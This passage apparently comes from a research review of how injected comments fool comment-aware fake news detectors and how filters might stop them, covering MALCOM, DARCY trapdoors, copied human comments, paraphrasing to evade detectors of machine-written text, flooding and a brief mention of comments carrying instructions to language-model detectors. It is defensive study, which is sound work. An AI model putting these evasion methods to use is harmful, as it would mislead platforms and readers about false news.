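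All three results also lean toward the workers having some ability to spot MALCOM's comments. Together, the workers gave about 125 correct answers out of 222, a total that guessing would reach less than 5% of the time. Combining different tasks is crude, and one worker may have given several of the answers, but a weak ability fits the data at least as well as no ability.

Reviewers with only a weak ability to spot injected comments don't make a useful filter, though. Le and colleagues suggest that if reviewers caught 60% of the injected comments, MALCOM would still succeed over 80% of the time with the remaining 40%. Their estimate leaves out genuine comments removed by mistake, and the second row of the table shows that workers also took about 42% of the human comments for machine-written ones. If they started with ten of each, they would leave about four injected comments and six genuine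 ones, an attack ratio of 67%. A reviewer who tossed a coin would remove half of each group and leave the ratio at 100%.

The workers had no experience of the task and saw only the text of the comments. Trained moderators might do better, especially if they could see an account's other posts. In 2020, before fluent language models were widely available to attackers, Lee told Defense One that platforms could use more human moderators or other machine learning methods, but "with only limited success for now".

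### Planted weaknesses

Universal triggers are a problem for a filter based on spelling and relevance. In Le and colleagues' version, the attack drew only on the 30 words most typical of the article's topic, so its phrases contained real words on the right subject. On GossipCop, the phrases' relevance score was almost as high as MALCOM's.

In his thesis, Le describes a different defence, DARCY, which exploits the way attackers find these phrases. To build a trigger, the attacker starts with a neutral phrase and repeatedly swaps in whichever words push the detector hardest towards the desired label across many texts at once. The search ends with a phrase to which the detector is unusually sensitive. DARCY plants such phrases, called trapdoors, in advance, so that the search is likely to find one of them.

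The method has three steps:

1. DARCY searches for suitable trapdoor phrases for the label it wants to protect. In the thesis's example, the phrase is "queen gambit" and the label is "positive".
2. It adds the phrase to negative texts, labels these copies positive, and trains the classifier on them along with the original texts. The classifier learns that "queen gambit" means positive.
3. It trains a second network to recognise texts that contain a trapdoor. When an attacker's search arrives at the planted phrase or something close to it, this network flags the result.

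The attack that DARCY is meant to stop used a two-word trigger to cut a convolutional classifier's accuracy to between 0.2% and 2.8% on two collections of short reviews. Le first tried a simpler filter, which discarded any text whose meaning had changed too much from the original, but accuracy recovered only to between 28% and 30%. That filter also would not work on comments, because an injected comment has no original to compare it with.

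DARCY detected over 99% of universal trigger attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary texts. In most cases across four public datasets, the classifier performed about as well on ordinary texts as it had before DARCY was added. These figures are much better than those for the filters above, but the task is narrower. The thesis's case study on fake news examines how triggers affect the readability of news articles, whose text a commenter cannot change.

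To protect a comment-aware detector, DARCY would have to detect a phrase hidden in one comment among many. It would help only against attackers whose search leads them to the trapdoors. A language model that writes misleading comments without consulting any detector would use a planted phrase only by accident. DARCY would also be harder than the spelling filter to add to a finished detector, because the trapdoors have to go in during training. The trapdoors are real weaknesses, so an attacker who learned a planted phrase could exploit it whenever the second network failed to detect it.

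### Accounts and timing

A filter can infer little about an author from a single ten-word comment, but forty such comments from the same account give it 400 words to analyze. It can also get more evidence by grouping comments from a set of accounts that behave alike.

Le and colleagues recommend two defences of this kind but test neither. A platform could let only users with verified identities comment, or it could use a system that detects fake accounts, such as one from 2019 that looks for them at registration. Le and colleagues could not have tested these defences on their data, because neither GossipCop nor PHEME included the user information that the full CSI detector needs. In both their study and the one by Tong and colleagues, the injected comments were only text, with no account history or posting times for a filter to check. The experiments therefore can't show how well account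 signals work, and they may make attacks look easier than they would be on a platform that monitors its accounts.

Account age is the simplest of these signals. A filter could ignore comments from accounts younger than, for example, 30 days, or give them less weight. This would stop an attacker who registers accounts on the day an article appears, but not one who prepared or bought them earlier. It would also discount comments from honest newcomers.

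Checking for duplicate text is more promising against some of the attacks described here. A filter can find near-copies by breaking each comment into overlapping runs of three or four words and measuring the share that two comments have in common. This could catch universal triggers, which reuse the same phrase, and the copied human comments in Koren and colleagues' attack. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* describes such comments as indistinguishable from the rest, which may be true for a classifier that sees only their wording, but a platform that stores old comments could find an exact copy in moments. The check would need to exempt very short comments, since thousands of people independently write "fake news" or "so sad". An attacker could also evade it by having a language model paraphrase each copy.

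A filter can link accounts that repeatedly comment on the same articles at about the same time, even when their comments share no wording. Suppose two accounts each comment on 20 of the 1,000 articles published in a month. If they chose articles independently and at random, they would have 0.4 articles in common on average. If they have ten in common, and each time post within a few minutes of each other, they are probably not acting independently. But people don't choose articles at random. Two fans of the same actress will keep commenting on the same stories about her, often soon after publication, so the filter has to compare suspected accounts with others that share their interests. It also needs activity on several articles to detect a pattern, so it is least useful for the first article that a new group of accounts attacks.

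## How much genuine evidence does a strict filter discard?

A filter removes some comments of both kinds. Suppose an article has an attack ratio of *r*, and the filter has a removal rate of *t* and a false removal rate of *f*. The filter leaves a share 1 − *t* of the injected comments and 1 − *f* of the genuine ones, so the new ratio is

r′ = r(1 − t)/(1 − f).

The ratio falls only if *t* is larger than *f*. Le and colleagues infer rates of *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3 for their classifier of machine-written text. At those rates, a ratio of 1 becomes 0.43, as in the earlier example of ten injected and ten genuine comments. An attacker could restore the original ratio by posting 23 comments instead of ten, because about seven would survive, along with seven of the genuine comments.

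On a test with equal numbers of injected and genuine comments, other pairs of rates would also give the classifier's accuracy of 0.68, as long as they differ by 0.36. The table compares three filters with such rates, each starting with ten injected and ten genuine comments.

| Removal rate | False removal rate | Injected left | Genuine left | Attack ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 58% |
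| 68% | 32% | 3.2 | 6.8 | 47% |
| 86% | 50% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 28% |

The strictest filter deletes half the genuine comments. It also produces the lowest attack ratio, so a defender who looked only at that ratio would choose it.

Used alone against MALCOM, Le and colleagues' spelling test would help the attacker by raising the attack ratio. The test discarded about a third of the real comments they retrieved but a smaller share of MALCOM's, so *f* is larger than *t*. If it removed 20% of MALCOM's comments (an invented figure), ten injected and ten genuine comments would be reduced to eight injected and 6.7 genuine, raising the ratio from 100% to 120%.

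The relevance test's false removal rate is unknown. Le and colleagues measured removals only among the comments their attacks posted. The human comments in that group came from other articles, so they were probably less relevant than an article's own comments. The one-third loss therefore comes from the spelling test alone, and the full filter would presumably discard more genuine comments.

### When few comments are injected

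Most articles are probably not under attack, so a filter that looks acceptable on a balanced test can do more harm than good. One example is a filter with *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3 applied to 1,000 comments, 50 of them injected.

| | Injected | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50 | 950 |
| Removed | 35 | 285 |
| Left | 15 | 665 |

The filter discards 320 of the 1,000 comments, and about 89% of those discarded are genuine. In return, the attack ratio falls from 5.3% to 2.3%. If none of the comments were injected, the filter would delete 300 genuine ones for no benefit.

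In general, genuine comments make up *f*/(*f* + *rt*) of those a filter discards. For at least half of the discarded comments to be injected, *f* can be at most *rt*, which here is 3.7%. The spelling test discards a third of genuine comments, about nine times that limit.

### Which genuine comments go first

The spelling test deletes any comment with two or more suspicious words, so it discards a larger share of comments from people whose spelling departs from the standard, such as those who write in slang, in dialect or in a second language. Even a modest difference in spelling can greatly increase the share deleted. The table below gives the chance that a comment fails if each word independently has a 5% or 10% chance of looking suspicious.

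| Length of comment | 5% of words look suspicious | 10% of words look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 6 words | 3% | 11% |
| 12 words | 12% | 34% |
| 20 words | 26% | 61% |

For a 12-word comment, doubling the rate of suspicious words nearly triples the chance of deletion. The filter also deletes longer comments more often, although they have more room for a reason or a source. Limiting the share of suspicious words rather than their number would treat long comments more fairly.

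The relevance test is most likely to reject short comments with no topical words. "Is this true?" would probably fail for the same reason as "I don't believe this" did in the earlier example. Yet *Enquiring Minds* (Zhao, Resnick and Mei, 2015) used such comments to find rumours early. According to the survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017), it used five search patterns for enquiries, including one that matches "is this true" and its variants. It then grouped the matching tweets by similarity and treated each group as a candidate rumour. A relevance filter in front of such a system would delete much of its input.

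Enquiries have limits as evidence. The survey reports a later objection that some rumours provoke no enquiries, so a method that depends on them will miss those rumours. A question also shows only that a reader wants to check a story, which may be true. Enquiries are easy to fake too. An attacker who wants to demote a real article could post "is this true?" from several accounts, and a filter that keeps every enquiry would let those comments through.

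Comments that refute an article can fail the relevance test too, because they may introduce facts and words that the article leaves out. *Single-Pass, Adaptive Natural Language Filtering* (2017) describes a filter for news forums that partly allows for this. It looks for comments that share words with the article, then adds new words from the best matches to its list of search terms, so later comments can match those too. It still removes over a third of entries, though many of these may be spam or copies.

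### What counts as evidence

Researchers who filter comments for reasons other than security disagree about which ones are worth keeping. *Scalable AI-Driven Analytics for User Engagement and Stance Detection on Social Media* (2026) describes a filter that drops lone emojis, bare links, promotional phrases and expressions such as "lol". The filter keeps "agree" and "great point" because such short comments often show the writer's stance.

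*Ahead of the Spread* (2026) uses a much narrower filter, which keeps only comments that interpret the news or contain signs of verification. On GossipCop, that left 4,098 of 180,902 comments, or 2.3%. Based on the paper's counts, the share was 5.6% on Weibo and about 3.8% on PolitiFact, although the paper reports 4.83% for PolitiFact.

If useful comments are that scarce, the overall false removal rate can be misleading, because it measures how many genuine comments a filter deletes but not which ones. Suppose 23 of 1,000 genuine comments contain a reason to believe or doubt the article. A filter that deleted only those 23 would have a false removal rate of 2.3%, even though it had removed all the explicit evidence. If it deleted 300 jokes and greetings instead, the rate would be 30%, but the detector might suffer little harm.

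Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, found more evidence in comments than the GossipCop figure suggests. They studied 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts that had attracted community notes, and their classifier labelled 15.1% of the comments as challenging the post and giving a reason or evidence. The classifier was 91% accurate on a test of only 100 comments, and it did not check whether the corrections were right. Their definition excludes "really?" and "fake news!", so it too leaves out the short enquiries and expressions of doubt that other researchers use.

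### Unequal error rates

The best evidence that text filters make more mistakes with some groups than others comes from moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in every one.

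Part of the problem came from the labels the classifiers learned from. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A comment filter trained on people's judgements of what looks "suspicious" could pick up a similar bias.

A newer study, *Not Safe for All* (2026), shows that the pattern varies with both the filter and the dialect. It tested safety filters that screen written requests to image generators, using the same requests phrased in several dialects. The table gives the share of harmless requests that one filter, NSFW-T, flagged.

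| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% |
| African American | 32.4% |
| Chicano | 43.8% |
| Indian | 15.7% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% |

Another filter in the study made the opposite error, catching fewer harmful requests in Jamaican and African American English, so we can't assume that every filter penalises every dialect. Still, a comment filter with NSFW-T's error rates would keep 84 of 100 genuine comments in Standard American English but only 56 of 100 in Chicano English.

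None of these filters tests for injected comments directly. Le and colleagues did not break down their one-third loss by dialect or first language, but a spelling test seems at least as likely as a toxicity classifier to treat dialects differently, because it acts directly on spelling. The loss could also reduce a detector's accuracy where local knowledge matters most. Members of a community may be the first to notice a false story about it, and a filter that wrongly flags their comments would delete the best evidence available.

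### What data cleaning has already removed

Le and colleagues excluded many genuine comments from their detectors' data during cleaning, when they kept only English comments with lengths from 5 to 20. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is presumably words. If so, "is this true?" was too short to be included, and a refutation of two or three full sentences was usually too long.

Cleaning also removed the links, so when a comment reads "this is false" and links to a fact-check, the detector receives the claim without the support. A comment containing only a link disappears. Zhang and colleagues found 1,734 comments that linked to recognisable fact-checks, spread over 359 of their 1,841 posts. About half of these comments appeared before anyone had written a community note. They are a tiny fraction of 2.2 million comments, but a detector able to follow the links might get more information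 from one of them than from dozens of opinions.

The spelling test removed a third of the comments left after this cleaning, so a platform that copied both steps would lose more than a third of its comments. The paper gives no count from before cleaning, but if cleaning had kept 60% of the original comments, the spelling test would have reduced that to 40%, a total loss of 60%.

Cleaning probably also makes filtering easier in the experiments, because the remaining comments are short, in English and fairly uniform. A filter on a real platform would also have to evaluate all the comments that Le and colleagues removed.

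### Filtering an article with few comments

A filter is most useful soon after publication, when an attacker needs to inject the fewest comments. But deleting a genuine comment at that stage also does more harm, because the article has few others.

Corrections arrive quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the first fact-checking comment appeared a median of 0.1 hours (six minutes) after the post, compared with 9.7 hours for the first community note. Among posts that received notes, 99.4% had a fact-checking comment before the note existed.

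A filter can easily delete these early corrections. If 15.1% of comments are corrections and comments are independent, about 19% of articles will have no correction among their first ten comments. A filter that removes 30% of genuine comments at random raises that to 33%. On a busy article, later comments soon replace the deleted ones, so the filter causes only a short delay, but a new article has no later comments yet.

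The formula for the attack ratio also becomes less reliable when an article has few comments, because it describes averages. For an article with two injected and five genuine comments, with *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, the formula gives a ratio of 17% after filtering, down from 40%. But there is a 51% chance that at least one injected comment survives, and if only one genuine comment refutes the article, there is a 30% chance that the filter will delete that comment.

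Studies of early detection give some idea of what a detector loses with fewer comments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, varied the number of comments in training and testing from 0 to 16. In their charts, detectors did best when the training and testing numbers were both large and about equal. The table shows the accuracy of their copy of dEFEND when they tested it with only two comments per post.

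| Dataset | Trained with 16 comments | Trained with 2 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| Twitter16 | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| Weibo16 | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| Weibo20 | 86.3% | 85.9% |

On the Twitter datasets, the detector did slightly worse when it had trained on more comments than it later received. Each gap amounts to only one or two posts, in test sets of 140 and 77 posts. On Weibo, the extra training comments helped a little.

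Filtering could also create a mismatch between a detector's training data and the comments it later receives. Le and colleagues added their filter to a detector already trained on unfiltered comments, so the detector would receive fewer comments per article than it did in training. A developer could avoid this by applying the same filter to the training data, but the filter would still discard genuine evidence.

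A filter may also change the style of the comments it keeps. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite comments in a more formal or playful style while keeping their meaning and length. Detection performance fell as they added more of these comments. Deleting every comment with unusual spelling would also make the remaining ones more formal on average, though the change would probably be much smaller.

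Other studies vary the time allowed for comments to arrive. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) reports that comments from the first hour worked nearly as well as the full set on two datasets, but not on a third that combined several sources. Most posts received many of their replies within that hour, so the result doesn't mean that a few comments are enough. *Detecting Fake News on Social Media* (2024) found that predictions based on user responses varied a lot at first and stabilized only after about 24 hours.

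None of these experiments varies the strictness of a filter and measures accuracy on unattacked articles. Giving a detector fewer comments is only a rough substitute, because a filter deletes comments selectively. It might reduce accuracy less than random removal if it deletes mostly noise, or more if it deletes mostly enquiries and corrections. Le and colleagues report their filter's effect on attacks, but not its effect on the detectors' accuracy when there is no attack.

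### Setting the threshold

How strict a filter should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *QuickStop* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2019) derives a rule that weighs these harms for whole stories. Its program observes retweets one at a time and updates the probability that a story is misinformation. The rule assigns a penalty *c*₁ to calling real news misinformation, a penalty *c*₂ to calling misinformation real, and a further penalty to each step that misinformation spreads while the program waits.

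If the program had to decide at once, it would minimise the expected penalty by declaring a story misinformation whenever the probability exceeded *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Since it can wait, it uses two thresholds, one on each side of that value, and keeps collecting retweets while the probability lies between them. With equal penalties for the two errors and a low penalty for delay, it reached an accuracy of 0.93 on Weibo after an average of 15 retweets. It used information about the users and ignored the text of comments, so the result doesn't show how well a comment filter would work.

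Let *D* be the harm from deleting a genuine comment and *K* the harm from keeping an injected one. The filter should delete a comment if the probability that it is injected exceeds *D*/(*D* + *K*). This threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal, and 75% if deleting a genuine comment is three times as bad as keeping an injected one.

That probability depends on how common injected comments are. With *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, a flagged comment has a 70% chance of being injected if half of all comments are. In the earlier example with 50 injected comments in 1,000, the chance is 11%. If deleting a genuine comment does as much harm as keeping an injected one, the filter should delete flagged comments in the first case and keep them in the second. The break-even point is an attack ratio of *f*/*t*, or about 43%.

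A fixed threshold therefore can't suit both a quiet day and a heavy attack. The platform doesn't know the attack ratio, but it could estimate it from signs such as a burst of comments from new accounts, and make the filter stricter only when those signs appear.

It is less clear whether the filter should be stricter on new articles. When an article has only a few comments, each one has more influence on the verdict, so deleting a genuine comment and keeping an injected one both do more harm. If the two harms grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. The platform could also wait, as QuickStop does, and rely on the article's text until more comments arrive. That avoids hasty deletions, but a fake article with convincing text will keep spreading in the meantime.

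## How do injected comments get past a filter?

A filter can separate injected comments from genuine ones only if the two differ in something it measures. Most filters assume that injected comments are badly spelled, off topic, recognisably machine-written or posted from dubious accounts. Attackers can avoid each of these faults, or ignore them and rely on posting many comments. They can also try to make the filter delete genuine comments.

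Most of the relevant experiments tested a detector without a filter. They show that certain comments change the detector's verdicts, but the claim that the same comments would get past a filter is usually an inference.

### Fluent comments on the right subject

Spelling and relevance tests work against attacks that misspell words or go off topic. MALCOM, which Le and colleagues trained for style and relevance, got past both tests more often than older attacks did. Training for style and relevance lowered its success rate against dEFEND on PHEME from 86.5% to 76.0%, but made no difference on average across the five black-box detectors on GossipCop. A general language model writes correctly spelled, relevant comments without special training.

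Tong and colleagues give the best evidence of how natural such comments look. Their two annotators accepted 90.6% of 540 comments, with 30 drawn from each combination of dataset, article label and kind of attack. Acceptance was similar for all three kinds of attack, from 89.4% for emotional manipulation to 92.1% for fact distortion. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement).

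The paper doesn't mention running this check on genuine comments, so the 90.6% has no baseline. People often wander off topic, so genuine comments might have scored lower. The result suggests that most of the generated comments would pass a test of fluency or relevance, but it doesn't show that readers would be unable to tell them from real ones.

Tong and colleagues also set three generated comments beside misleading content from real events. One real post from the time of the Lushan earthquake in China appealed for help finding family and gave a name, a hospital and contact details. The generated comment calls the appeal credible because of these details. Another generated comment repeats a version of the false theory that the Boston Marathon bombing was staged, which is also the subject of the real content beside it. It is therefore unsurprising that the comments resemble the real content,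 and Tong and colleagues say that these examples are not a representative benchmark.

They also used a sentence encoder to turn each comment into a vector, then measured how far each vector was from the average of the genuine comments' vectors. The generated comments were slightly farther away on average than the genuine ones, by 0.25 standard deviations for fact distortion, 0.32 for logical confusion and 0.35 for emotional manipulation.

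Suppose a filter deleted every comment beyond a certain distance from the centre, and suppose the distances of genuine and generated comments were normally distributed with the same spread. A threshold that discarded 5% of genuine comments would then catch only 8% to 10% of generated ones. The table shows what would happen to logical confusion comments at three thresholds, starting with equal numbers of injected and genuine comments.

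| Genuine comments discarded | Injected comments caught | Attack ratio after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 96% |
| 20% | 30% | 87% |
| 50% | 63% | 75% |

Even after deleting half the genuine comments, the filter would leave three injected comments for every four genuine ones. A classifier that used the whole vector might do better, because two comments at the same distance from the centre can be very different.

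An attacker can also aim fluent comments at a particular detector. In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to find the words that made detectors more likely to predict "real" or "fake". They then had a language model write comments using those words, and tested the comments on dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa, a general language model that developers can train as a classifier. In the abstract, they describe the attack as competitive with MALCOM and other methods, with higher success rates, and say that the comments remained natural and relevant, but they give no figures and don't mention a filter.

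A platform could respond by checking what a comment claims instead of how it reads, but that is slow and expensive. An invented report of 47 hospital cases looks the same as a nurse's honest one until someone contacts the hospital. A filter that deleted every claim it couldn't confirm would also delete many early corrections. A comment can also carry instructions, which a detector built on a language model may follow instead of treating the comment as evidence.

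### Comments that people wrote

A classifier that looks for machine-written text has nothing to detect in a comment that a person wrote. Koren and colleagues take a comment from one article and add it to another with the opposite label. To promote a fake article, for example, they add a comment from a real one.

They choose comments by individual influence, which is the change in the detector's confidence that an article is fake when the comment is added to the article with no other comments. Suppose a detector gives a real article a 30% probability of being fake with no comments, and 21% with one comment from a fan of the actress in the article (the numbers are invented). The comment's influence is −9 percentage points, so it is a candidate for promoting a fake article. This influence is measured on the comment's original article, and the comment may have a different effect on another.

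Koren and colleagues tried topic-specific comments, which resemble the target article in theme, and generic comments, which have little to do even with the articles they came from. Both kinds had to have influence in the desired direction, and a threshold could restrict the choice to those with the strongest influence.

They attacked dEFEND, TextCNN and RoBERTa on GossipCop and PolitiFact, and prepared the data in the same way as Le and colleagues. Each attack added a single comment. Only verdicts that changed from correct to incorrect counted as successes. Their 2024 abstract reports the findings in words, without the rates themselves:

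- Both kinds of comment matched or beat MALCOM in nearly all cases. They also matched or beat CopyCat, the method Le and colleagues used to retrieve human comments, which ignores influence.
- TextCNN, the least accurate detector at 69%, was the easiest to fool. dEFEND and RoBERTa were both more than 80% accurate, but dEFEND resisted the attacks better.
- Topic-specific comments were particularly effective for fake news promotion.
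- The attacks worked better on articles that had no other comments.

Koren and colleagues repeated the attack with RoBERTa, TextCNN and a recurrent detector as surrogates, assuming the attacker had access to the datasets. The success rates were again comparable to or higher than those of CopyCat and MALCOM in nearly all cases. But two of the surrogates have the same design as two of the targets, and the abstract doesn't report results for those pairings separately from the harder ones, where the designs differ.

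The comparison with CopyCat may also be uneven. CopyCat picks one comment at random, while Koren and colleagues selected several candidates for each article to improve the chance of success. They don't explain in the abstract how they got from several candidates to one posted comment. If they counted an attack as successful whenever any candidate worked, the success rate would rise with the number of candidates. For example, if five independent candidates each had a 20% chance of success, at least one would work on 67% of articles.

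The argument that injected comments can evade filters is strongest for classifiers of machine-written text. Such a classifier should flag reused human comments about as often as other human comments, so it would discard evidence without changing the attack ratio. For example, at a false removal rate of 30%, ten injected and ten genuine comments would become seven of each.

A relevance test might catch many of the generic comments, since they have little in common with any article. Topic-specific comments should pass more often. The spelling test would remove some comments of both kinds, but an attacker with a large collection could choose ones without errors. The 2024 abstract reports no test against either filter.

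A platform can look for exact copies of old comments, but it has to store and search those comments to do so. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, a 2022 paper from the same research group, proposes another defence, which is to filter out comments with properties that the researchers had identified as adversarial. The paper describes this as an area still being explored. Neither that work nor the 2024 abstract reports a test of such a filter.

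A filter that deleted every comment whose individual influence exceeded a threshold, in either direction, would remove good refutations along with attacks, because both have a large influence. Deleting only comments that push towards "real" would make promotion harder, but it would also bias the detector towards calling articles fake.

The filter would also have to run the detector once for each comment and once with no comments, which is 1,001 runs for an article with 1,000 comments. Because it would examine each comment alone, several comments with modest influence could each pass and still change the verdict together.

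### Paraphrased comments

Classifiers of machine-written text work only if programs leave recognisable traces in what they write. *XDAC*, by Go, Kim and colleagues, describes a classifier for Korean news comments that reached an F1 score of 98.5%, although the comments are short and informal. The traces they found included a tendency towards formal constructions and a lack of the repeated characters that Koreans type to show laughter.

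They also ran the classifier on 5.24 million comments from Naver, a large Korean news platform, and it flagged 27,029 of them, or 0.5%, as potentially machine-written. Even if a person wrote every flagged comment, the false removal rate would be about 0.5%, below the 30% that Le and colleagues inferred for their classifier. The count doesn't show how many machine-written comments the classifier missed.

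Formality and missing laughter are stylistic, so rewording a comment might remove these signs. The best-known evidence that paraphrasing works comes from passages much longer than a typical comment. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues (2023) trained a program to paraphrase machine-written text. Paraphrasing cut the detection rate of one detector, DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. The detector and the language models in the study are now several years old.

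More recently, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025), in *Attacking misinformation detection using adversarial examples generated by language models*, used rephrased text to attack classifiers that look for propaganda, false claims, rumours and hyperpartisan news. They limited the number of queries to what a moderation system might realistically allow an attacker. Because those classifiers judge a text's credibility rather than its authorship, the study is more relevant to filters that look for suspicious content than to detectors of machine-written text.

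Neither study measures how well paraphrasing works on ten-word comments. An attacker has fewer ways to reword a short comment without changing its meaning. A paraphrase may also replace the words that influenced the fake news detector, so the comment may become less useful to the attacker even if it becomes harder to filter.

A platform can add paraphrases to its classifier's training data. Krishna and colleagues propose that the company running a language model store everything the model writes, then check whether a suspicious text resembles any of it. In their tests, this caught 80% to 97% of paraphrases while flagging 1% of human texts. A news platform can't do this alone because it doesn't have the stored text. The method also fails if the attacker runs a freely available model on their own computer. Another drawback is that the company has to keep records of what its customers generate.

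Paraphrasing would also help an attacker hide a copied human comment from a search for duplicates. But if a language model does the paraphrasing, a classifier may detect the result as machine-written. A platform could therefore use both checks to make each form of evasion harder, though it would also remove more genuine comments. If each check wrongly removed 5% of genuine comments and their errors were independent, together they would remove nearly 10%.

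### Accounts with a good record

Filters that score accounts rely on an attacker's accounts behaving differently from everyone else's. The research on this point mostly concerns detectors that use an engagement graph, which links each article to the accounts that shared or discussed it. A graph neural network classifies the article using information about those accounts. If accounts that usually share reliable news also share a fake article, the article may look more reliable.

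In 2023, Haoran Wang and colleagues attacked such detectors by simulating an attacker who controls several types of account, from bots to people paid to post. They used reinforcement learning to decide which accounts should engage with which articles. They tested the attack on two collections of real misinformation, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In 2024, Lanjun Wang and colleagues published a related attack in *Bots Shield Fake News*, which Tong and colleagues list among attacks on user graphs.

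The 2023 attack changes which accounts engage with an article, not what they write. It relies on the detector treating the wrong accounts as reliable. A comment filter that favors accounts with a good record could have the same weakness, but the experiment didn't include such a filter. A platform may also have evidence that isn't in the graph, such as signs that several accounts belong to the same person.

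Account checks can still make attacks more expensive. Suppose an established account costs $10 and the attacker uses eight on each article. The accounts cost $1.60 per article if each survives for 50 articles before the platform removes it, and $40 per article if each survives for only two.

Stricter identity checks would raise that cost, but they would exclude people who will only comment anonymously. A hospital employee who knows that a story about the hospital is false may be unwilling to say so under their own name.

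### Outnumbering the genuine comments

An attacker doesn't need to disguise every comment if enough of them get through. Let *G* be the number of genuine comments on an article, *t* the removal rate and *f* the false removal rate. To reach an attack ratio of *R* after filtering, the attacker must post about

n = RG(1 − f)/(1 − t)

comments. The table uses a ratio of 40%, at which MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time in the white-box test on a recurrent detector. Other detectors and other comments may need a different ratio.

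| Removal rate | False removal rate | Comments needed beside 20 genuine ones | Comments needed beside 1,000 genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 8 | 400 |
| 70% | 30% | 19 | 934 |
| 90% | 5% | 76 | 3,800 |
| 99% | 1% | 792 | 39,600 |

If a filter performs at the level Le and colleagues inferred for their classifier, an attacker needs only slightly more than twice as many comments as without a filter. A very accurate filter multiplies the number needed by about 100, and a burst of 792 comments on an article with 20 genuine ones would be easy to notice.

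The calculation assumes that the filter judges each comment independently. In practice, if one comment gets through, similar comments will probably get through too, so the attacker may need far fewer comments than the table shows. But if the filter detects the pattern they share, it may delete all of them.

The published experiments give only partial support for flooding. In Le and colleagues' black-box test, injecting extra comments seemed to help MALCOM but did little for the older attacks. In the white-box test, all the attacks performed about the same once they injected more than one comment. Extra comments therefore seem to help most when they already influence the detector in the direction the attacker wants. These tests used at most 20 existing comments, and none of them tested a flood of comments against a filter.

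The timing of injected comments may matter as well as their number. Le and colleagues measured their detectors' accuracy using the first ten comments on each article. If six injected comments arrived early enough to be among those ten, they would outnumber the genuine ones no matter how many people commented later. A filter would help more if it ran before the ten comments were selected, because later genuine comments could then replace the deleted ones. If it ran afterwards, the detector would have only four comments left.

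A platform can limit how often an account may comment, or count near-identical comments as one. Rate limits would force an attacker to use more accounts, but they would also slow down people who reply several times to correct a false story. Merging similar comments would remove the effect of repetition, but if ten people independently wrote "this is fake", their comments would count as one.

### Making the filter delete genuine comments

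An attacker can also try to make the filter remove genuine comments. This would probably help most with fake news promotion, because without refutations the detector has to rely on the article's text. Koren and colleagues report that their detectors were less accurate when an article had no comments, so removing the genuine ones could help the attacker even if the filter also removed every injected comment.

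The danger arises when the filter's decision about one comment depends on other comments. At least three kinds of filter have this property:

- A filter may become stricter when it suspects an attack. Obvious spam could trigger the stricter setting, and the attacker would not care if the filter then deleted the spam. If the false removal rate rose from 5% to 30%, so would the average risk of losing a genuine refutation.
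- A filter may delete every comment in a group of duplicates. If other accounts copied a genuine refutation, the filter could delete the original along with the copies.
- A filter may link accounts that comment on the same articles at about the same time. Controlled accounts that followed an honest commenter around could make that person look like a member of their group.

These arguments are based on how the filters work. None of the comment studies tests them, and a real filter might have safeguards against such evasion.

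The closest experimental evidence comes from email. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make one spam filter useless. The attacker's messages contained many ordinary words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking legitimate mail. A comment filter could have a similar weakness if it retrained automatically on comments that users reported.

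Some remedies are simple. A filter can keep the earliest copy of a duplicated comment, and a platform can have someone review reported comments before using them for training. The platform can also hold suspicious comments back instead of deleting them, then restore the genuine ones once the burst has passed. Holding comments back delays corrections, though, and the attacker may only need the fake article to go unflagged for a few hours.

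Judging each comment on its own would remove the problem, but the filter would then have to ignore bursts, duplicates and coordinated accounts. It could use only the comment's few words and the record of the account that posted it.

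## Can a detector limit each comment's influence instead of deleting it?

About a third of the real comments that Le and colleagues retrieved failed their spelling test. Robust aggregation would keep those comments but limit their influence. It works well when the genuine comments mostly agree and clearly outnumber the injected ones, but badly when only a few commenters know that a story is false, because a rule that limits the influence of a few attackers also limits that of a few well-informed readers.

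Simple arithmetic shows how the basic rules behave. The experiments on more elaborate rules come from other settings, such as users' flags on news, 3D scans and question answering.

### Means, trimmed means and medians

Suppose a detector scores each comment from 0 (the article looks real) to 1 (it looks fake), combines the scores, and labels the article fake if the result is at least 0.5. It could combine them with a mean, a median, or a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. In the examples below, that share is 20% at each end, rounded down to a whole number of comments.

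Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the values an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like, whatever the other values are. A single value can do this to the mean if it is extreme enough. The 20% trimmed mean breaks down at slightly more than 20%, and the median at 50%.

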